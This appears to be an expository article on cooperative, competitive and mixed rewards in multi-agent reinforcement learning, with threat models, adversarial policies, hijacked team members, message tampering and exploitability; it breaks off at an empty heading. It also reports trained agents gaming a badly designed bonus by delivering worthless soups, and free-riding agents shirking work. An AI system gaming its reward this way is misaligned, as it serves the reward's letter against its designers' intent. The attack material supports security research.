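# Cooperative, competitive and mixed rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what each means for attackers

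## What do cooperative, competitive and mixed rewards mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or players in a video game. The designer can make the rewards cooperative, where all agents receive the same reward; competitive, where their rewards are directly opposed; or mixed, where their interests agree on some points and clash on others. This choice matters for security because it determines which agents have a reason to harm the others.

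### From one agent to several

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field's theory, define it by five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, for example the position of every piece on a board. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions, and it usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

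$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The agent doesn't know $P$ or $R$ beforehand, so it has to learn from experience which policy has the highest expected return.

A Markov game extends this model to $N$ agents. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A^i$ and its own reward function $R^i$. All agents act at once, and their joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$ determines, together with the current state, the probabilities of the next state and the reward of every agent. The expected return of agent $i$ from state $s$ is then

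$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\pi^i$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. It follows that no policy is best in isolation. A driver who always yields gets along well with impatient drivers, but two drivers who always yield will sit at the junction forever. Learning also becomes harder, because the environment that each agent faces keeps shifting while the others learn. Zhang and colleagues point out that this invalidates the usual convergence proofs for single agents, which assume an environment with fixed rules.

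Agents rarely see the full state, so *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an observation function $O(s, i)$ in its definition of the game, which gives player $i$ its own view of state $s$. Each player's policy maps this view to an action. A poker player, for instance, sees her own cards and the ones on the table, and has to guess the rest. Game theorists call such a game a partially observable stochastic game ("stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game).

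### Four reward structures

The definition of a Markov game puts no restriction on the reward functions, and the familiar classes come from adding one. With a shared reward, all agents receive the same reward at every step:

$$R^1 = R^2 = \dots = R^N.$$

In the cooperative case, every agent has the same return, roughly like two people carrying a sofa downstairs, who get it down together or not at all. One could in principle treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and apply single-agent methods, but in practice each agent has to act on its own partial view. The model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has states, actions and observations for several agents but one reward function for the whole team.

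*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark of this type, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier and sees only what lies within a fixed radius. The team as a whole earns reward for damaging and killing enemy units and for winning.

Some researchers use "cooperative" slightly more loosely. In the team-average model that Zhang and colleagues describe, agents may have different and even private reward functions, and the aim is to maximise their average reward. A policy change can therefore raise the average while leaving one agent worse off. "Cooperative" here describes the designer's goal for the team, and the agents' individual rewards may still conflict.

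In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards cancel at every step:

$$R^1 + R^2 = 0.$$

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's reward is exactly the other's loss. A bet between two friends is an everyday example, and the board game Go and two-player poker have long served as benchmarks. A game with more agents is also zero-sum if all their rewards add up to zero, but this condition is much weaker, because two of three players can gain together at the expense of the third. Most of the theory for zero-sum games therefore deals with two agents. The two-agent model is also useful where no real opponent exists. An engineer who wants a robot to cope with uncertain conditions can treat the uncertainty as an opponent that always works against the robot, and then optimise for the worst case.

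Team-versus-team games combine the two structures above. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022) formally defines them with two teams of $n$ agents, labelled $1$ and $-1$. At each step, every agent receives its own team's reward, $r^1$ or $r^{-1}$. If $r^1 + r^{-1} = 0$, the teams' interests are directly opposed. Football is an everyday example, and the capture-the-flag mode of the video game Quake III Arena is a well-known test environment. This structure needs its own name because a game can meet the many-player zero-sum condition even when teammates have identical interests. For example, if five players each receive $+1$ and their five opponents each receive $-1$, the ten rewards add up to zero.

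In a general-sum game, the rewards need not satisfy any such condition. The term therefore covers everything above, but researchers mostly use it for mixed-motive games, in which agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, drivers at a junction each want to go first, but they all want to avoid a crash. The smallest formal example is the prisoner's dilemma, which has one state and one step, and in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. The total reward can be 6, 2 or 5, so the players can gain together by cooperating, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced versions of such dilemmas as Markov games, where the choice plays out over many steps.

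### Two senses of "mixed" and a loose sense of "competitive"

The word "mixed" causes confusion because researchers apply it to two of these structures. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of attacks and defences in multi-agent reinforcement learning by Standen, Kim and Szabo (published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025), uses two competing teams as an example of a mixed environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses "mixed-motive" only for settings where each agent has an individual reward and cooperative and competitive motives coexist. Zhang and colleagues use the word both ways. They equate the mixed setting with general-sum games among self-interested agents, but also include zero-sum contests between teams.

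When two teams compete, any two agents are either fully aligned or fully opposed, and everyone's side is known from the start. In a mixed-motive game, any two agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, so the same neighbour can be a partner at one step and a rival at the next. The terms "team-versus-team" and "mixed-motive" distinguish the two cases.

Competitive environments also include more than zero-sum rewards, according to Standen and colleagues. The smallest departure from zero-sum is a constant-sum game, in which the players' final payoffs add up to a fixed number $k$, as when they divide a pot of money. Subtracting an equal share of $k$ from each payoff turns this into a zero-sum game without changing anyone's incentives.

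Other departures do change incentives. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an arena for StarCraft battles in which learning algorithms control both teams. Each team receives a reward for harming the enemy and a penalty for its own losses, and both teams receive a penalty if neither destroys the other within the time limit. The designers added this last rule to discourage teams from hiding. It also gives the teams a common interest in avoiding a stalemate, so the game is competitive but not strictly zero-sum. If nearly every battle ends with a winner, this common interest will hardly show in the results, but theorems about zero-sum games still do not automatically apply.

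### The label depends on who counts as an agent

Researchers class the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as cooperative, although it is a war game. *MARPO* (2025), which proposes a new training method, presents it as a widely used benchmark for cooperative learning. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that StarCraft is normally a competitive problem, but their version is cooperative because the enemy army is not an agent in the formal sense. The game's built-in program controls the army with hand-written rules, and the army neither receives a reward nor learns. To the learning team, it is a harmful part of the environment that does not adapt to what the team has learned.

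The enemy may be even simpler than its designers believed. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight copy of the benchmark, reports a test on three of the battles in which agents acting at random fought the built-in program at different difficulty levels, with the random numbers kept the same. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The researchers then removed the built-in program altogether, and concluded from this further test that it never gives the enemy units any orders. The units' only instruction comes from a script in the map file, which tells them to advance towards a certain point and attack what they meet.

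Leroy and colleagues give the formal reason why a scripted enemy leaves a cooperative problem behind. Take a team-versus-team game and hold the policy of team $-1$ fixed. For the remaining team, one can average over the enemy's actions to obtain an ordinary transition function:

$$P'(s' \mid s, u^1) = \sum_{u^{-1}} \pi_{-1}(u^{-1} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, u^1, u^{-1}),$$

where $u^1$ and $u^{-1}$ are the joint actions of the two teams. The enemy has disappeared into $P'$. What remains is one team with one shared reward and partial observations, which is a Dec-POMDP. If the enemy's rules depend on earlier events, its memory simply becomes part of the state. But if the enemy learns, $\pi_{-1}$ changes during training and $P'$ changes with it, so the reduction no longer works and the same battle is a team-versus-team game.

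Whether a team's opponents also learn affects what the team learns. In 2022 Leroy and colleagues modified the benchmark so that both sides could learn, and trained 210 teams on each of two maps. Some teams trained only against a scripted team that walked across the map and shot at the nearest enemy. Others trained against themselves, and others within a population of five learning teams. The trained teams then played each other and were rated with the Elo system from chess. Those that had trained against the script did worst, and the best teams came mostly from the populations, although for one of the three learning methods the differences on the larger map were small. However, the scripted team outperformed all the trained teams on the larger map.

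More recent work supports this. Li and colleagues note that many algorithms easily win close to 100% of their battles against the built-in enemy. When they paired eight algorithms so that both teams kept learning, win rates fluctuated throughout training, and no algorithm dominated in all seven balanced scenarios. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because two opposing teams cannot both win nearly every battle. Li and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from Benjamin Ellis and colleagues, who found that two standard algorithms did about as well as usual when their agents could observe only their own identity number and the time step. A team can win this way only if the enemy does much the same thing in every battle.

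A trained enemy is also part of the environment, just as a scripted one is, if it has stopped learning. The problem is then still a Dec-POMDP. *SLICR* (2026), for example, trains enemy teams by reinforcement learning, freezes them, and then uses them as opponents in SMAC-HARD, a 2024 extension of the benchmark that lets outside programs control the enemy. If the environment picks one of several frozen enemies at random for each battle, the enemy's identity becomes a hidden part of the state. SMAC-HARD also has a self-play interface, as *MARPO* notes, which lets both sides learn. Because the enemy in a "cooperative" benchmark is fixed, a good score is weak evidence of how well a team would do against an opponent that adapts to it.

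### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most reward when the other agents' policies are fixed. A team that trains against a frozen enemy is looking for a best response to that particular enemy, and what it learns may do badly against another one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium and may have several.

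Both concepts assume that each agent influences the others only through its own actions in the game. An attacker may have other means, such as tampering with a sensor, and describing those means requires a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what it can do and what it knows, and should also state when the attack takes place. Standen and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and sorted the attackers' goals into four groups. By their lists, 27 papers study attacks on reward, in which the attacker tries to lower the victim's return or raise its own. Another 15 study attacks meant only to change the victim's behaviour in some way. In three papers the attacker tries to make the victim choose a particular action, and in four it tries to steer the victim into a particular state.

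A white-box attacker knows the inside of the victim's neural network, while a black-box attacker can only learn from how the victim behaves. Some attacks need no information about the victim, such as randomly disturbing its actions.

Poisoning attacks tamper with rewards, actions or data during training, while other attacks interfere with a finished system. The survey covers only attacks on finished systems. The distinction is less clear when agents keep learning after deployment, because an attacker who disturbs such an agent also changes the data it later learns from. For this reason, Standen and colleagues caution against retraining an agent online while it is under attack.

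Access, finally, is where attacks on several agents differ most from attacks on one. The survey distinguishes five routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | Replaces or distorts the action that the victim has chosen | Control over how the victim's commands take effect |
| Changed observations | Alters what the victim sees | Access to its sensors, or to objects in their view |
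| Changed messages | Intercepts and alters a message between teammates | A position on the communication channel |
| Malicious messages | Sends the victim new messages | The ability to send messages |
| Misleading legal moves | Takes permitted actions that lead to situations the victim handles badly | A place in the environment |

The survey calls the last route "natural adversarial examples". It includes adversarial policies, which an attacker trains to make a particular victim fail using only moves the environment allows. The other routes can overlap in practice. Some systems deliver messages as part of an agent's observations, so changing a message also changes an observation. An eavesdropper who replaces an entire message does much the same as an attacker who sends a new one, except that the victim believes the replacement comes from a trusted teammate.

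Researchers have studied the routes very unevenly. Most of the work up to 2023 concerned changed observations, often of single agents playing video games, whereas the survey found just two papers on changed messages and two on malicious ones. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), by the same researchers, addresses this gap with methods for choosing which agent to attack, which message to alter and when. These methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested, which suggests that good targeting helps an attacker in some systems and makes little difference in others.

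The survey also ranks misleading legal moves as the most feasible route, since the attacker only needs to take part, but the most difficult and least effective. This ranking is a judgement, and the survey lists a measured comparison of the routes as future work.

The reward structure limits which of these attacks a formal model can represent. Standen and colleagues argue that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent any of the five routes, because all its agents share one reward and none has a reason to attack. A Markov game can represent malicious messages and misleading legal moves, since both are ordinary actions by another agent with its own reward function. To represent changed observations, actions and messages, the model needs an additional component between the true state and the victim's view of it, or between the victim's choice and what the environment carries out. The survey proposes two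 extended games with such a component and with limits on the size and timing of the changes.

The conclusion about Dec-POMDPs seems slightly too strong given the StarCraft example. A Dec-POMDP can include an attacker whose behaviour never changes as part of the environment, like a scripted enemy, but it cannot model an attacker that learns, because that attacker needs a reward the team does not share.

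## Who gains from doing harm under each reward structure?

An agent in a fully cooperative team cannot raise its own return by lowering a teammate's, whereas an agent in a two-player zero-sum game can raise its return only by lowering its opponent's. In mixed-motive games, some harmful actions raise the attacker's return and others lower it, so the result depends on how much the attacker cares about its own reward.

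### Shared and opposed rewards

Agents with a shared reward have the same expected return, whatever policies they follow. Suppose agent $i$ changes its policy and this lowers agent $j$'s return by an amount $d$. Agent $i$'s own return then falls by $d$ too:

$$\Delta V^i = \Delta V^j = -d.$$

A member that maximises the shared reward therefore never gains by harming a teammate. A warehouse robot that blocks an aisle, for example, delays a delivery that would have earned it reward. Any attack must come from outside the team or from a member pursuing some other goal, such as one that someone has hijacked.

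An attacker's goal may not be part of the game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who makes one brand's self-driving cars crash to help a competitor. Market share is not part of the cars' reward functions, so studying those functions would not reveal this motive.

A team can be vulnerable even when none of its members has a motive to harm it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) expect victims trained in zero-sum games to be harder to exploit than victims from positive-sum settings, which may have learned to cooperate in exploitable ways. They do not test this comparison, but driving shows why it is plausible. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in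 collaborative games like driving. A driver who crosses at a green light without slowing relies on everyone else to stop at red. Braking at every green light would protect against an attacker but would be a poor way to drive in normal traffic.

In a two-player zero-sum game, $V^1 = -V^2$, so raising one's own return by $d$ lowers the other player's by $d$. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks on competing agents with limited views, explains that an attacker only has to maximise its own agents' reward to discover the victim's weaknesses. In a zero-sum game with three or more players, the attacker's gain may come at the expense of someone other than the intended victim.

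An attacker who takes over an agent can also ignore that agent's original reward. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who controls one of two agents and minimises the other's return. The two then play a zero-sum game, whether their original rewards were cooperative, competitive or mixed. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, likewise treat the attacker's reward as the opposite of the victim's. In both papers, the attacker wants only to do damage, but many attackers also want something for themselves.

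### Three goals that come apart

Consider an attacker who faces a victim with a fixed policy and can choose one of three actions:

| Action | Attacker's payoff | Victim's payoff | Attacker's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 2 |

A selfish attacker picks A, which is hardly an attack, because it leaves the victim better off than any other action would. An attacker who wants the largest lead picks B, giving up one point to lower the victim's score by three. An attacker who wants to do the most damage picks C, even though it earns the attacker nothing. The "optimal attack" on the same victim in the same game therefore differs for each of the three goals.

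In a zero-sum game, every payoff pair has the form $(u, -u)$. The selfish attacker maximises $u$, the lead-seeking attacker maximises a lead of $2u$, and the destructive attacker minimises $-u$, so all three choose the same action. With a shared reward, the pairs have the form $(u, u)$. The selfish attacker still maximises $u$, but the destructive attacker now minimises it, so their goals are exact opposites. The lead-seeking attacker has no preference because the lead is always zero.

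Trained agents show similar differences. Guo, Wu and colleagues (*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, 2021) note that most real two-player games are not strictly zero-sum. Designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add small rewards for natural movement and penalties for breaking rules. The researchers trained attackers against fixed victims in four simulated robot contests and in StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, an attacker trained to maximise its lead over the victim won 98% of games, while one trained with an older method to maximise only its own reward won 31%. The difference was smaller in three of the robot contests, at about 8 to 24 percentage points, probably because one robot's gain there is usually the other's loss.

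A third attacker, whose only objective was to minimise the victim's reward, never won or drew in StarCraft II. The two sides start in opposite corners of the map, and the victim has usually built an army by the time the attacker reaches its base. To do damage in this game, an attacker must first do some work that benefits itself, such as gathering resources.

The gap between 98% and 31% reflects both the attacker's goal and the method used to train it. Guo and colleagues designed a training method that, in theory, guarantees that the lead improves steadily. When they pursued the same goal without this guarantee, the attacker failed completely in StarCraft II.

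In the fourth robot contest, a sumo match between four-legged robots, neither method found a good way to win. The game counts a match as a draw if a robot falls from the arena without touching its opponent, so the attacker that maximised its lead learned to jump off deliberately and avoided defeat in about 88% of matches. The attacker that maximised its own reward stood still. Forcing a draw makes sense for an attacker that values denying the victim a win.

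Which goal is realistic depends on the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider pure damage unrealistic in many applications, because a hostile car with this goal would crash into its victim without regard for its own safety. This objection is weaker if the attacker controls the car remotely and loses only the car. Developers also train systems against adversaries with such goals. In *Keep on Going* (2025), for example, a humanoid robot trains against an adversary that maximises the difference between its own expected return and the robot's.

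### The common part and the competitive part

One can see where the three goals diverge by splitting each payoff pair in two. Let $a$ be the attacker's payoff and $b$ the victim's. Then

$$(a, b) = \left(\frac{a+b}{2}, \frac{a+b}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2}, -\frac{a-b}{2}\right).$$

The first pair is a game with a shared reward, and the second is a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game splits in this way, and in only one way. Write $c$ for the common part $(a+b)/2$ and $d$ for the competitive part $(a-b)/2$, so that $a = c + d$ and $b = c - d$. The three actions then look like this:

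| Action | Common part $c$ | Competitive part $d$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

The selfish attacker maximises $c + d$, the one who wants the largest lead maximises $2d$, and the destructive one maximises $d - c$. All three try to increase the competitive part, $d$. The selfish attacker also tries to increase the common part, $c$, while the one who wants the largest lead ignores it and the destructive one tries to reduce it.

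The split also gives a rough idea of how mixed a game is. The parts should be compared by how much each varies between actions, since adding a constant to every payoff changes nobody's choice. Here the common part varies by 4.5 and the competitive part by only 1, so the players' interests mostly agree. Even so, an attacker can do harm without being very spiteful. If it maximises $a - \lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on hurting the victim, it switches from A to B once $\lambda$ exceeds one third, and to C only once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5.

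An agent can gain from harming another without any spite. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If the first vendor is at the beach, the second earns $80 at the airport or $100 at the beach. Moving from the airport to the beach therefore gains the second vendor $20 and costs the first $300. The common part of each vendor's payoff falls by $140, but the competitive part shifts by $160 in the second vendor's favour, which leaves the second vendor $20 better off.

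The same split works for a whole Markov game if both agents discount later rewards equally. Returns are sums of rewards, so splitting the rewards at every step splits the expected returns in the same way.

The method requires both payoffs to be in comparable units. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, assume that players value outcomes in money and can pay each other, because they use the split to calculate a fair agreement between the players. In reinforcement learning, the scale of a reward is often arbitrary. If the designer doubles all the victim's rewards in the three-action example, the victim's best policies stay the same, and so do the choices of the selfish and destructive attackers. But the leads become −2, 3 and 4, so the attacker who wants the largest lead now picks C instead of B. Anyone who studies this goal therefore has to justify the scale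 on which they compare the two rewards.

### Why a fixed victim makes the attacker's problem easier

In all these games, an attacker who faces a fixed victim has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, because averaging over the victim's actions makes the victim part of the environment, like a scripted StarCraft army. Gleave and colleagues use this step for an attacker $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$ with a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. Once the victim's actions are averaged out, the probabilities of the next state and the attacker's expected reward depend only on the current state and the attacker's own action. The result is a Markov decision process, and the attacker's best response is an optimal policy for that process. The game doesn't have to be zero-sum, so the attacker can use a standard learning algorithm to maximize its own reward $R_\alpha$, its lead $R_\alpha - R_\nu$ or the damage $-R_\nu$.

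The attacker doesn't need to know $\pi_\nu$, because it can learn by playing against the victim. In contests between simulated robots, Gleave and colleagues found policies that reliably beat most of the victims, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victims had. The last two goals do require some information about the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can see this reward at each step, which is reasonable when the reward depends on visible events such as destroyed units. Peng and colleagues argue that rewards are often private in systems with many parties, so they instead reward their attackers for visible damage to the victims and for delaying the victims' task.

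Fixed victims are common in practice. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers usually test a model for a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further training does not introduce new faults. This also gives an attacker an unchanging target. The reduction still holds if the victim varies its behaviour according to a fixed rule. Guo and colleagues' attack still worked against a victim that chose at random between two trained policies each round.

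If the victim keeps learning, the reduction no longer works, and an attack that was optimal may stop working. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against a particular attacker, it learned to resist that attacker, but repeating the attack found a new weakness. If both sides learn, the process may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who each choose the move that beats the other's last one can cycle forever. Liu and colleagues report that common forms of adversarial training, in which victim and attacker learn in turns or at the same time, can also fail to converge.

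If the victim learns, the attacker also has to consider how its actions will change the victim's later behavior. Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. A selfish attacker should defect every round against a victim that always cooperates, earning 5 each time. But if the victim learns after two rounds to defect as well, the attacker earns only $5 + 5 + 8 \times 1 = 18$ over the ten rounds, compared with 30 if both had kept cooperating.

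If the victim's learning rule is fixed, the attacker can in principle turn the problem back into a single-agent one by adding everything the victim has learned to the state. For a neural network, this means adding every weight, and the attacker usually can't see the weights.

### Harm inside a team without an attacker

The argument that teammates have no reason to harm each other holds only if the shared reward is everything they maximise. This fails when effort has a private cost. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which each agent's utility is a shared reward minus its own cost:

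$$u_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i).$$

In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target with forces $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the ideal total force is 1, the shared reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$, and each robot's utility is this reward minus $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$ for the force it exerts. The pair does best when each pushes with a force of 0.4, which gives both a utility of −0.10. But if one robot reduces its force to 0.3, its own utility rises to −0.09 while its partner's falls to −0.125. At the Nash equilibrium, each pushes with a force of one third and has a utility of about −0.11.

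Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains that if nobody can observe an agent's effort directly, it is rational for the agent to cut corners. The problem can grow with the size of the team. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of test environments, gives a formula for the effort of each of $n$ agents at a symmetric equilibrium:

$$a^* = \left(\frac{\omega\beta}{n c}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

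Here $\omega$ scales the team's output, $c$ is the cost of a unit of effort, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra effort loses its effect. Each agent increases its effort until the cost of another unit equals its share of the extra output. With $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the number of agents cuts each agent's effort to a quarter.

Learning agents also reach equilibria in which one agent free-rides. Qu and colleagues built a simple version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, in which agents share a reward for putting onions into a pot but are penalized individually for moving and colliding. With a standard learning method, one agent avoided moving and left the work to its partner in all 30 training runs. Two free-riders from different runs performed badly when paired. A free-rider is not rewarded for harming its teammates, but they incur the penalties it avoids.

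Individual bonuses can also damage cooperation. Developers often add them because the final reward comes too rarely for agents to learn from it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. The team earned an average of 65.6 from its deliveries when the chefs split each bonus equally, but only 0.4 when the whole bonus went to the chef who performed the action. In Kalai and Kalai's terms, a bonus of 3 for one chef consists of a common part of 1.5 and a competitive part of 1.5, and splitting it equally removes the competitive part.

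Urgun and Gungor conclude that the supplier stops passing ingredients because it receives no credit for them. But the supplier received half of the reward for every delivered soup, so passing ingredients would eventually have increased its own reward. The chefs probably rarely got far enough to learn this, since teams trained on the delivery reward alone earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows that badly placed bonuses can prevent agents from learning to cooperate, not that refusing to cooperate is their best policy. The effect disappears if the learning algorithm optimises only the team's total reward, because that total is the same whichever agent receives the bonus.

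A third exception is harm to the designer. Agents that share a reward cannot gain by harming one another, but they can all gain by harming the person who wrote the reward function. Overcooked's original bonuses include 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one that no customer ordered. In 150 test episodes, agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all worthless, including 386 that contained one onion instead of the required three. Sharing the bonuses reduced the problem, but teams still delivered an average of 1.2 worthless soups per episode.

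One type of bonus avoids these changes in incentives. It assigns a number $\Phi_i(s)$, called a potential, to each state and pays agent $i$ the discounted change in potential:

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

Under potential-based reward shaping, an agent that receives a bonus for entering a promising state loses it on leaving. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, these gains and losses cancel except for the starting potential, so no policy gains an advantage. Urgun and Gungor note that earlier research has proved that such bonuses preserve the game's Nash equilibria. Most bonuses used in practice do not have this form.

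Teammates can also harm each other by mistake. Two robots that meet in a corridor may both move to the same side and collide, although each chose what looked like the best action. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices when each agent takes the action it estimates to be best. They look for warning signs in these estimates. For example, if two agents share a reward and judge the same state, but one expects a return of 100 and the other expects 20, at least one of them must be wrong.

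Gross and colleagues found that, in most of the settings they tested, starting situations with large disagreements exposed more failures than situations chosen by random or genetic search alone. But they measured failure by low reward, which cannot distinguish a coordination failure from one agent playing badly, or identify an attacker. One should therefore check how often the team fails without an attacker before blaming a compromised member for a poor result.

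### Which attackers fit which reward structure

An attacker's position determines how it can act on its motive. An opponent is an agent in the game whose reward conflicts with the victim's. A compromised member belongs to the victim's team but follows another goal. An outsider has no role in the victim's task.

A hijacker may have only partial control over a compromised member. Liu and colleagues model this with an agent that follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and its original policy otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return changes by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This bound is weak when future rewards count heavily. With $\gamma = 0.9$, returns can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 5%.

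Outsiders can attack in different ways. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who can disturb the agents' observations but cannot read them. Peng and colleagues instead place neutral agents in the victims' environment, such as an extra car on the road. These agents take no part in the victims' task and use only ordinary moves, yet they reduced the victims' success rates by 40% to 96% in six StarCraft and driving scenarios.

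| Reward structure | Opponent | Compromised member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Does not fit: every agent in the game has the same reward, and a scripted enemy is part of the environment | Makes sense, but only with a goal other than the shared reward | Makes sense: the motive lies outside the game |
| Two-player zero-sum | Makes sense: the opponent gains exactly what the victim loses | Does not fit: neither player has a teammate, and an attacker who takes over the other player is an opponent | Makes sense, for example if someone bets on the result and tampers with a player's sensors |
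| Team-versus-team | Makes sense: in a zero-sum contest, one team gains what the other loses | Makes sense: the member may secretly work for the other team | Makes sense: harming one team also helps the other |
| Mixed-motive | Makes sense, but one must state whether the attacker wants reward, a lead or damage | Makes sense only if some agents form a group with a common goal that a member can betray | Makes sense, but harming one agent may help or hurt the others |

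## What counts as an attack when the opponent already wants to win?

In a two-player zero-sum game, every opponent tries to lower the other player's return. An attacker has the same aim as an honest opponent and makes the same legal moves, so its play counts as an attack only if it differs in some other way. A good starting point is the most a player can lose to any opponent.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

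John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for games with finitely many actions, and Lloyd Shapley extended it to zero-sum Markov games in 1953. Let $V^1$ be player 1's expected return from the start of the game. If player 1 commits to a policy first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply, the most that player 1 can secure is

$$v_{\text{first}} = \max_{\pi^1}\min_{\pi^2} V^1_{\pi^1,\pi^2}.$$

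If the opponent commits first and player 1 replies, the opponent can hold player 1 down to

$$v_{\text{second}} = \min_{\pi^2}\max_{\pi^1} V^1_{\pi^1,\pi^2}.$$

By the theorem, the two numbers are equal as long as the policies may include random choices, so the player who replies has no advantage. This common number, $v$, is the value of the game. A player with an equilibrium policy therefore earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent. This holds even if the player publishes its policy, because the opponent still can't predict how the random choices will turn out.

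The guarantee covers only the average over many games, so a single game can still go badly. It doesn't extend to sensor tampering or to games with three or more players.

Most policies fall short of an equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond its own game value. For player 1's policy, this is

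$$\text{expl}(\pi^1) = \max_{\pi^2} V^2_{\pi^1,\pi^2} - v^2,$$

where $v^2 = -v$ is the value of the game to player 2. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The value is 0, and the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. Now suppose that a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's options are:

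| Opponent plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

An equilibrium player would not gain this 0.25, because it averages 0 against every opponent, including the one who favours rock. To profit from the mistake, an opponent has to play paper more often, which makes it vulnerable to scissors. Li and Huang study this trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Their agent calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it, and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds a set limit. Against one strongly flawed opponent, a compromise strategy achieved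 46% of the gain from a full best response, with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

Poker researchers treat this kind of exploitation as a skill. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that uses earlier hands to exploit weak opponents and remains competitive against equilibrium strategies. The same behaviour would count as an attack in a security paper, so looking for an opponent's mistakes is not enough to distinguish an attack from skilled play.

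### Estimating exploitability in large games

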